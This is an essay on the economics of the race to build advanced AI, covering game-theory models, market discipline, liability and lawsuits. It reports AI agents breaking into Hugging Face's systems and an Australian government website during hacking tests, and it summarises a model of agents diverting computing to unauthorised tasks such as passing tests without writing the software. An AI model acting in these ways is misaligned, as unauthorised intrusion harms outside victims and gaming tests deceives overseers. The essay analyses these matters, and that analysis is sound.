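*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the race to build superintelligent AI is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is small. Many people who think a pause is hopeless describe the race that way. In the post's model, two companies or countries each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. Let q be the chance that whoever builds it loses control of it. If the builder keeps control, it gains W and the other side loses W. If the builder loses control, both sides lose D. If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first. If neither builds, nothing changes.

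| Your expected payoff | The other side pauses | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **You build** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the other side builds, building is better by (1 − q)W, since doom is equally likely either way. If the other side pauses, building is better only if (1 − q)W is more than qD. Pausing is therefore the best reply to a pause when

q > W/(W + D).

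The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If doom is only as bad as winning is good (D = W), the threshold is W/(2W), or 50%. If D = 9W, it is W/(10W), or 10%, and if D = 99W, it is 1%. The post calls D = 9W a fairly conservative assumption and D = 99W plausible.

A reader of the post objected that winning might be worth much more to the decision-makers. If they expected superintelligence to save them from ageing and death, W could be close to D and the threshold close to 50%. D also includes only the losses the decision-maker cares about. For the selfish founder in the earlier example, with $1bn to gain and a life worth $10bn to lose, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

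The threshold also assumes that both sides have similar beliefs. Suppose D = 9W for both, but one side puts the chance of doom at 20% and the other at 5%. The worried side would pause if the other did. The optimistic side would build whatever the other did, and once the worried side knew that, it would build too. As in Polborn's model, the least cautious player determines the outcome. Both sides will pause only if each believes that the danger is high and that the other believes it too.

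Above the threshold, as in any stag hunt, each side must be sure enough that the other has really paused. If p is the probability that the other side pauses, comparing the expected payoffs shows that pausing is better only if

p > (1 − q)W / (qD).

The table gives the confidence each side would need:

| How bad doom is | Threshold | If the chance of doom is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
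| D = W | 50% | would build anyway | would build anyway | 67% |
| D = 9W | 10% | would build anyway | 44% | 7% |
| D = 99W | 1% | 19% | 4% | 0.7% |

The value of inspections depends on how dangerous the two sides think the technology is. Exactly at the threshold, a side would need to be 100% sure that the other was pausing too. Just above it, a pause is possible in theory, but the slightest doubt would end it. Well above it, even poor verification might be enough.

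Another weakness of the argument is that it assumes the same chance of doom whether one side builds superintelligence alone or both race, although racing makes AI more dangerous in most of the other models. Suppose D = 9W, and the chance of doom is 20% in a race but only 5% if one side builds alone and takes its time. Building alone is then worth 0.95W − 0.45W = 0.5W, which is better than a mutual pause. Pausing while the other side builds is worth −1.4W, and racing is worth −1.8W. Each side wants to be the only builder, but would rather pause than race if the other side builds. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An agreement to pause would then need enforcement, even though both sides know that the chance of doom in a race is far above the threshold.

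### Which results hold across the models?

In all these models, competition can push developers to take more risk than they would choose together, but reducing the number of competitors doesn't reliably make development safer. Having fewer competitors is usually safer in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but more dangerous in Polborn's when the prize is small. Even in Gan's model, where fewer is better, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53%. The chance is 6% under a common rule, so a single determined rival is enough to create most of the extra risk.

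The models also seem to differ on whether greater danger makes firms more cautious. In Fudenberg and Koh's model and in the stag hunt, greater danger makes restraint easier. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. It finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. That model compares moving first with following, and a firm that follows can't escape the catastrophe either.

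The two results are compatible. In the stag hunt, a side that expects its rival to build will also build unless doom is certain. Greater danger makes a joint pause more attractive, but a race remains possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm slows down whatever its rival does, but only when the hazard is very high. Danger therefore gives developers a reason to seek an agreement, but they may still fail to reach one.

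The most consistent finding, shared by Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Polborn, and Gan, is that races generally become more dangerous when a slight advantage is more likely to decide the winner. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a slight advantage on who wins cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, about as much as removing one of the three labs. Nobody knows how much a few months' lead is worth to an AI developer. It may be worth much less than developers fear if customers can easily switch to whichever model is best that month, but it may be extremely valuable if the first company to automate AI research can stay ahead for good.

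## Do markets and courts already make AI developers pay for harm?

In most models of the race, a disaster ends the developer's business. Most real accidents are smaller, and a developer may pay for them through lost customers, a lower share price or damages. So far, these losses seem to match the harm much more closely when the victims are paying customers than when they are outsiders.

### Why safety might pay for itself

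A company that uses an AI model to answer its customers suffers from the model's mistakes, so it should be willing to pay more for a reliable one. This is a form of market discipline, the pressure on a firm from customers, investors, insurers and staff who punish unsafe conduct. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that uncertainty about AI's risks is a major reason companies hesitate to adopt it. To keep up sales, some suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses from legal claims. These move part of the harm back to the supplier.

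Tomei and colleagues describe four channels for this pressure: insurance, outside audits, procurement (the standards that buyers set) and due diligence (the checks that investors make before investing). Large buyers probably have the most power. Two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If either refused to buy a model until an outside auditor had tested it, Anthropic would probably arrange the audit. Employees who own shares also have a financial interest in safety, because they lose money if an accident lowers the share price.

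Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society. One reason to doubt that they can is that customers and investors punish a company by leaving it, which protects them only from some harms. Switching to a more reliable chatbot spares a customer the old one's errors, but leaving a developer for fear that it will cause a pandemic gives the customer no protection, because the pandemic would reach the rival's customers too. Punishing a developer for that kind of risk is a public good, so each customer does better to buy the best model and leave the punishing to others.

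### One provider and several clients

Even for ordinary errors, the company that could most easily prevent the harm may not be the one that gains from preventing it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

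The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then bargains with each client over the fee. The clients can add safety training of their own, which benefits only themselves, before they compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. A client wants the total amount of safety data behind its chatbot to be at least

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here b is the cost of accidents with hardly any safety training, β is how quickly that cost falls as data accumulate, λ is the price of data, and A is how much profit the client loses when its costs rise.

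A client with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can undercut its rivals and take some of their sales. The client counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are partly a transfer from one firm to another. Clients therefore invest more than would be best for their joint profit. With m clients whose products are similar to degree γ (between 0 and 1), A exceeds the figure that the industry would use by a factor of

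(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

For five clients and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas give these results when the clients do some training of their own:

| How similar the clients' products are (γ) | Safety data, compared with the best amount for industry profit | Compared with the best amount for profit and consumers' gains from buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

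The best amount of investment in safety for society could still be well above what the clients choose, because neither benchmark counts the harm that accidents do to the people who use the chatbots. More competitors also don't guarantee more safety. As clients are added, each one makes less profit and is willing to invest less.

The provider has the opposite problem. Its training makes every client's chatbot safer, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose five agencies each lose $2m a year to chatbot errors, and the provider could prevent all of them for $7m a year. The agencies would gain $10m a year, but if the provider could capture only half of that in higher fees, it would earn an extra $5m and would not spend the $7m. The agencies would be willing to cover the remaining $2m together, but each one negotiates its own fee.

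In Tsoy's model, the shortfall can be large. Suppose clients pay by subscription, the provider has half of the bargaining power, and the benefit of its data to clients grows with the square root of the amount. As long as clients still add training of their own, the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The provider's return grows with the number of clients, so it doesn't always invest too little, and with enough clients it may do all the safety training itself.

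AI developers resemble the provider more than the clients, so the model gives some reason to expect underinvestment even where market discipline works. But Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training.

### Prices and shared losses

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, adds a loss that firms share. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent can use it for the work the owner wants or divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without writing the software that the test was meant to check. The agent's objective has two parts: the firm's profit and a score from the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity up to the point where

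m × (profit from one more unit of useful computing) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

The right-hand side is what one more unit of diversion adds to the score. It falls as diversion b rises, and b₀ sets how fast. The weight on the score is ψ. On the left-hand side, m is the share of income people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms at once. The probability of that disaster rises with the total computing that all the agents divert.

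Diversion has two opposing effects on the agent's choice. It makes useful computing scarcer, and it reduces firms' demand for workers, so wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful computing then earns more profit, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also makes the shared disaster more likely, which lowers m. The agent then expects less from useful work, while the score is worth as much as before, so it diverts more.

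If the second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle in a good state or a bad one. In one of Pinter's illustrations, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, agents divert about 3% of computing capacity in the good state and about 87% in the bad one. The formulas imply that the chance of disaster is about 14% in the good state and about 99% in the bad one. In the bad state, agents divert capacity partly because everyone expects a disaster to wipe out the profits from useful work.

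Pinter chose those numbers to show that two outcomes are possible. To get more plausible numbers, Pinter asked leading AI models for estimates, and their central estimates produced a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because the estimates are guesses about quantities that nobody has measured. The feedback also depends on assuming that a disaster would reduce profits more than it would reduce the agent's score. If both fell by the same proportion, the feedback would disappear.

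The external cost would remain even then. Each firm bears the cost of its own wasted computing but treats the risk of a shared disaster as something it can't affect. In the model's basic version, firms therefore tend to install too much AI capacity. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking what agents do can make people better off. Spending more on checks without reducing capacity may not help, because it raises wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable and tempt the agents to divert more. The result about capacity can reverse when there are two industries, because expanding AI in one can raise prices in the other and draw the other industry's agents back to useful work.

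### Who paid for the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The incident is a useful test of market discipline because the victim was an outsider. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained control of part of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, products or services.

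Hugging Face had to contain the attack and work out what had happened. Its staff used an AI model to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. There seems to be no public estimate of what the response cost. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100m worth of computing power to help researchers and developers build better cyber defences, which wouldn't have compensated Hugging Face. OpenAI had not publicly agreed by the end of July, and no payment to Hugging Face seems to have become public since.

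OpenAI did bear some costs of its own. By early August it had spent 3 million hours of chip time investigating the incident. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this time at between $4m and $15m, and Forlini's best guess was about $7m. OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget, in which case the investigation delayed other research rather than requiring extra cash. The company also promised tighter network restrictions and better monitoring, and one of its engineers said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

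The incident therefore made OpenAI more careful, and perhaps its rivals too. Anthropic searched its records afterwards and found three unrelated cases in which its AI had done the same kind of thing. But the fixes came after the harm, and some may have been cheap. Delangue told Forlini that constantly monitoring agents' activity "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. If they are right, OpenAI had skipped inexpensive precautions, while most of the immediate damage fell on somebody else.

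Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI much. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, which began just before the break-in, and attributed this largely to the quality of their models. OpenAI might have done better without the break-in, so it may still have lost sales. But the comparison suggests that customers can choose a better model despite a serious accident, at least when the accident happens to someone else.

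Investors could impose a bigger penalty. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect its share price when it went public. For a company worth $1tn, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $10bn, over a thousand times Forlini's estimate of the clean-up cost. Market discipline could therefore be strong even if few customers left, but only if investors expected such accidents to reduce future profits.

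Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July. A victim can't sue an unknown attacker, so the threat of damages depends partly on developers monitoring their agents and admitting responsibility.

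### Australia and the first lawsuits

The delay was much longer when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes health spending statistics. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agent got in on 18 June and that OpenAI says it discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but officials still had to investigate at taxpayers' expense.

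OpenAI later apologised and promised money for better cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also admitted that it should have responded better. Australia got an offer of help without going to court, while Hugging Face apparently got no such offer. The public was watching, and a national government can regulate OpenAI or stop buying from it, which most victims cannot do.

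The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident came from a third party, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the claims. The group wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but it doesn't ask for damages. To show that it has a right to sue, it argues that the hack forced it to divert staff and money. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

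The complaint cites a California law that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes one possible defence against liability, but it only helps victims who sue. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November non-profits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control. Either lawsuit could change what developers do if it succeeded, but a ban on dangerous conduct wouldn't compensate anyone for past harm.

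### Deaths and copied books

Families have had more success getting companies to pay. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

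OpenAI has faced similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued it in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits over suicides and delusions followed that November. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing among other things that he had broken its terms of use.

Such cases avoid several of the problems that protected DuPont, but it is still hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, because people who confide in one may already be at risk of suicide. Secret settlements also make it hard to tell whether the companies paid anything close to the cost of the harm, and leave other developers with little idea of what they would pay for a similar death.

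As with pollution, AI developers are less likely to pay damages for smaller effects on many people. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic acknowledged that the effects of regular AI use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood", The New Republic reports.

The law can deal with many small losses when it sets damages for each one. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5bn for downloading their books from pirate websites, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US copyright law allows fixed minimum damages for each work, so the owners didn't have to prove how much each copy had cost them, and a class action combined their claims. No similar set of fixed damages exists for the harm done by an AI agent that breaks into a computer system or a chatbot that worsens someone's depression.

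### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's draft prospectus contains evidence for and against the view that markets push AI developers towards safety. In the draft, which Reuters saw in September 2026, the company wrote that "the market will reward" building reliable and trustworthy AI. But it also told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and it did not disclose how much it spent on them (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

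Neither statement deserves much weight by itself. A company selling shares wants investors to believe that its strategy will be profitable, and its lawyers want to mention every risk in case investors sue. The public version, filed in October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, some of them routine. Still, if Anthropic had good evidence that safety spending raises profits, it would have had a strong reason to present it.

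Anthropic also wrote that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. thezvi notes that the company held about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, although it had committed several times as much to future computing contracts. The limit seems to come more from competition than from a lack of money. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that frequent releases are part of staying at the frontier. The cost of spending a month on extra testing is therefore much easier to see than the sales that the testing might protect.

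Some passages describe how an accident might force Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense, or expose it to lawsuits over the harm. Anthropic would bear these costs itself, which gives it a reason to test its models before release. It has also tried to make safety a selling point with business customers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

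Anthropic warned, however, that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Chemical companies' reputations were linked in the same way after Bhopal. A shared reputation gives Anthropic an interest in its rivals' safety but no direct way to make them pay for it.

Insurance could make careless developers pay more before an accident happens, as it did for risky drillers in Texas. But Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If no insurer will cover that risk, developers won't pay a premium that reflects it. Better-designed insurance might cover more of it, but for now insurance gives developers the least incentive to prevent the largest harms.

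Share prices also do little to penalize a developer for raising the risk of extinction. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who sold a reckless developer's shares and bought a careful one's would be no better protected. A higher risk of extinction makes every long-term investment less attractive, so it gives investors little reason to prefer the careful company. Investors have more reason to care about accidents that would ruin only one developer.

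### Which harms come back to the developer?

| Harm | Who suffers first | What the developer has paid or might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a product | Paying customers | Lost sales, lower fees and some indemnities |
| Use of pirated books | Authors and publishers | $1.5bn in Anthropic's case |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Users and their families | Undisclosed settlements by Character.AI and Google |
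| Break-ins by AI agents | Other companies and governments | Investigation, repairs and some voluntary help |
| An accident that discredits the industry | Rival developers | Its own share of the damage, but not its rivals' |
| Slow harm to many users | The users | Little, unless somebody can prove the cause |
| A catastrophe | Everyone | At most, everything the company owns |

Developers already have a strong reason to fix what annoys their customers and some reason to prevent harm that a court can trace to them. They have much less reason to prevent harm to people who can't identify the developer responsible, prove what caused the harm or take their business elsewhere. The record is short, though, and some of the lawsuits could still change this.

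This should affect which kinds of safety work developers fund, as well as how much they spend. A developer that responded only to these pressures would spend heavily on reliability and on filters that keep a chatbot from embarrassing a client. It would spend less on isolating dangerous tests or on checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Some of the reliability work would also reduce the larger risks, since an agent that stays within its instructions is less likely to break into another company's systems.

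## Could ignorance, optimism or rivalry between states explain it better?

A developer that had to pay for every accident might still spend too little on safety because it didn't see the danger coming, thought it unlikely or found no useful safety work to fund. Its government might also press it to hurry. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, making developers pay for disasters has little effect on a developer that expects none. One can also argue that AI development is too slow, because innovators keep only a small part of the benefit they create.

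### Nobody can foresee the effects

One explanation is that developers go wrong because nobody can predict what a new kind of AI will do to the world over decades. A developer would suffer in a catastrophe too, so it would have a strong reason to prevent one if it knew exactly what its models would do. If ignorance is the cause, a company without rivals would make the same mistakes. Developers would also err in both directions, sometimes holding back harmless systems, and they would change course when new evidence arrived even if their incentives stayed the same. The remedy would be research into the effects of AI rather than a tax on AI.

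Some recent events fit this account. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw little sense in slowing AI development, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he thought the situation "totally different", because there was much more evidence of what newer models could do and how they failed. OpenAI temporarily slowed down after its own security incidents and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. But those incidents also threatened OpenAI's reputation, so its response may have had as much to do with incentives as with new knowledge.

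Finding out about a danger also costs money. In the example of five firms, a disaster costs the firm that causes it $100bn and society as a whole $1,500bn. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cause the disaster, and a $10bn test would find the fault in time to fix it. The test is worth $30bn to society but only $2bn to the firm, so the firm skips it, and the disaster, if it happens, comes as a surprise. DuPont's executives similarly refused to pay for a study of PFOA's effects. Ignorance is a separate explanation only for dangers that no affordable test would have revealed.

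### The optimists build first

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe how well-meaning people can cause harm even when their interests don't conflict. Suppose each of several people could alone take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. If their judgments vary, the most optimistic person's judgment determines whether the step is taken.

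Suppose that launching an AI system would do one unit of net harm. Each developer estimates the value of launching, with a random error that has a standard deviation of one unit, and launches if its estimate is above zero.

| Number of developers | Chance of a launch if each decides alone | Chance of a launch if they go by their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3% |
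| 20 | 97% | almost 0% |

The table assumes that the errors are independent. Developers who read the same research would make similar mistakes, so their number would matter less and sharing estimates would help less. Giving every developer a veto would prevent some beneficial launches. If the launch would do one unit of good, at least one of five developers would wrongly block it 58% of the time.

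If optimism were the main explanation, the leading developers would think the risk small, and sharing their evidence would do a lot to solve the problem. In a commons, people can ruin the pasture even when they agree on the facts. The heads of the leading developers don't sound like optimists. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10–25%. In January of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". They may still be optimistic in believing that AI is safer in their own hands than in a rival's.

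Optimism probably has more effect on who works for a developer, because when worried people leave, those who remain are less worried on average. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because of safety concerns, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). Sharma reports that two Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, left within a few weeks of each other in 2026. Coxon warned that companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

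Incentives can also shape beliefs. A commenter in the online discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* recalls that smokers and employees of tobacco companies were much less likely than other people to think smoking very dangerous. Another points out that herdsmen can agree to penalize overgrazing if they all accept that their pasture is deteriorating, but that it is hard to agree on a penalty when people dispute whether the risk exists. Optimism can therefore block the usual remedy for a tragedy of the commons even if it didn't cause the problem.

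### Is there anything to buy?

Developers might spend little on safety because more money would achieve little. Nobody knows how to make sure a very capable model will keep doing what people want, and hiring twice as many researchers might not produce the answer much sooner. If so, even a developer that cared about everyone equally would spend little. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend drops to zero if spending is ineffective enough.

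This explanation fits the hardest research problems better than it fits ordinary precautions. The head of Hugging Face thought that OpenAI had neglected basic monitoring of its agents, which requires no scientific breakthrough. A developer can also gain time for research by delaying a model. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially if developers used the time to improve alignment. Extra time may also be more useful than it used to be, because AI agents now speed up safety research. But these are the opinions of people who already favour more caution, and nobody has measured how much risk a year of research removes.

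The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks that developers are "massively underinvesting" in safety even by the standard of their own interests, and that shifting resources to it would lead to wider use of AI and more sales. If so, external costs can't explain this part of the shortfall. A selfish firm would buy every safety measure that pays for itself, so one that doesn't is making a mistake. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues by contrast that developers already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and points out that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same.

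The two views can be reconciled. Meta could lose customers if its agent misbehaved, so the delay may have been a safety measure that paid for itself. The delay doesn't show that Meta would accept a similar one to prevent harm to outsiders.

### Rivalry between states

Perhaps companies would slow down if their governments let them. If pressure from governments were the main cause, AI development would be just as rushed in a country with one developer as in a country with five. Officials would punish companies that held back, and the pressure would ease if the rival country slowed down.

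There is some evidence of this in the United States. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said he wouldn't slow AI down. Dawn (2026) reports that the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal concerned how the military could use the models, not how fast Anthropic developed them, but other developers could still conclude that restraint hurts a company.

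The same government has also slowed developers down. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that fears of cyberattacks led officials to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Investors may apply more constant pressure. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7tn on scaling up AI over five years, and developers need to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. American developers would compete with one another for customers even if China had no AI industry.

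Rivalry between states is also an external cost problem, with countries in the place of firms. A government that lets its companies hurry gains an economic and military advantage, while the whole world shares the risk of a catastrophe. Unlike firms, though, governments can forbid dangerous work. The researcher Carl Shulman notes in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies* that the American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from recklessly building AI that might overthrow them, but he thinks they would need to be much more convinced of the danger to do this while a foreign rival carried on. Rivalry between states may therefore explain why governments haven't made companies invest more in safety better than it explains why companies underinvest.

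### Is development too slow?

When a company invents something useful, imitators soon copy it and prices fall, so customers get most of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations. Pigou had given scientific research as an example of an investment that rewards the investor too little, and Nordhaus's estimate suggests that the gap between the investor's reward and the value to society is very large. If the estimate applies to AI, companies have too little incentive to develop it, and society might want them to go faster.

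However, a developer can be too slow and too careless at the same time. Suppose that one of the five firms would keep 2% of the benefits of a new model and bear a fifteenth of the harm from a disaster, as in the earlier example. It would launch the model only if the expected benefits were more than three times the expected harm, which is too cautious, because society would gain from the launch if the benefits exceeded the harm at all. But the firm would still refuse to pay $3bn for a safety measure that prevents $15bn of expected harm, because the measure is worth only $1bn to the firm, whatever its share of the benefits. A government could correct both errors by subsidizing research and requiring the safety measure.

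Speed and care are harder to separate when the precaution is a delay. Suppose that another month of testing would prevent $15bn of expected harm but cost society $10bn by postponing the model's benefits. A firm with a rival would also lose $2bn of business to it during that month. Society loses nothing from this transfer, because the rival gains what the firm loses.

| Effect of a month's testing | Society | A firm without rivals | A firm with a rival |
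|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | +$15bn | +$1bn | +$1bn |
| Benefits postponed | −$10bn | −$0.2bn | −$0.2bn |
| Business lost to the rival | $0 | $0 | −$2bn |
| **Total** | **+$5bn** | **+$0.8bn** | **−$1.2bn** |

Only the firm without rivals does the testing. If the month of testing prevented only $6bn of harm, society would be better off without it, but the firm without rivals would still gain $0.2bn from it and would delay the model for too long. Nordhaus's figure is therefore a good reason to expect a monopoly to be slow. It is much weaker evidence about an industry in which a month's delay can lose a company its customers. It is also an average over half a century of ordinary innovations, few of which could have killed anyone.

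Barnett, who has often commented on these questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advanced AI could speed up medical progress, so a long delay would mean that many people now alive die of diseases it might have cured. Barnett wants to balance speed against safety rather than accelerate regardless of the risk.

About 60 million people die each year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. By a rough calculation, even if AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die waiting if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That is about a thirteenth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, and three-quarters of it for someone who puts it at 1%. If AI cured only some diseases, fewer people would die because of the delay, so it would not have to reduce the risk as much.

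### When developers share the danger

Barnett and Shulman debated developers' incentives on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. Barnett argued that AI developers would enjoy the technology's benefits and would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so their private interests should already include much of what matters to society.

This argument is stronger than it may look, because the head of an AI company also hopes for a cure for cancer and doesn't want to die. Their interests differ from those of other people of the same age and outlook only because they also stand to gain money, fame and power. Another billion dollars might not tempt a billionaire to accept even a small risk of death.

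Shulman replied that those extra gains are large. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on what it sells while its competitors earn margins of 50%, so its survival can depend on keeping up. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with powerful AI. Shulman gave the example of Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared that Google's leaders would control the technology. Most importantly, each developer counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals have already created.

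Suppose five founders each value their own life at $10bn, and each can gain $1bn by cutting a corner that carries a 5% chance of extinction. A founder who acts alone gains $1bn and loses $0.5bn in expected value, so cutting the corner is worthwhile. If all five do it, the combined risk is about 23%, which costs each of them $2.3bn in expected value, and they would all have been better off if nobody had cut the corner. But the fifth founder to decide already faces a 19% risk from the other four, and cutting the corner adds only about four points, so the founders create far more danger than they want even though they all share it.

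Barnett answered that Musk is unusual and that executives such as Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft mostly want ordinary profits. Barnett accepted that competition makes developers go faster and take more risk, but doubted that it makes the pace much faster than is best for society. Other forces slow AI down, such as export controls, tariffs and future regulation. Politicians get the credit for these measures, while people all over the world are harmed by slower progress.

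Neither of the two wanted a permanent ban, and both thought that competition speeds up development, though they disagreed about how much. Shulman predicted that, without competitors, most leaders who really expect to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities would want a year or two for safety work as they approached it. Amodei asked for something close to that in 2026.

### Do developers ask for limits on everyone?

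Barnett suggested a way to test the theory. If developers were caught in a tragedy of the commons, they would lobby for measures that slowed everyone down, and go as fast as they could in the meantime. Barnett knew of no such lobbying and took this as a sign that developers didn't want a much slower pace.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Pigman, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). On 28 July employees of several developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not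 to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped to word the letter. But the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later. thezvi praises this wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. For the same reason, the letter is weaker evidence that developers want a slower pace. According to a count that thezvi quotes, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed it, but many of the most senior researchers did.

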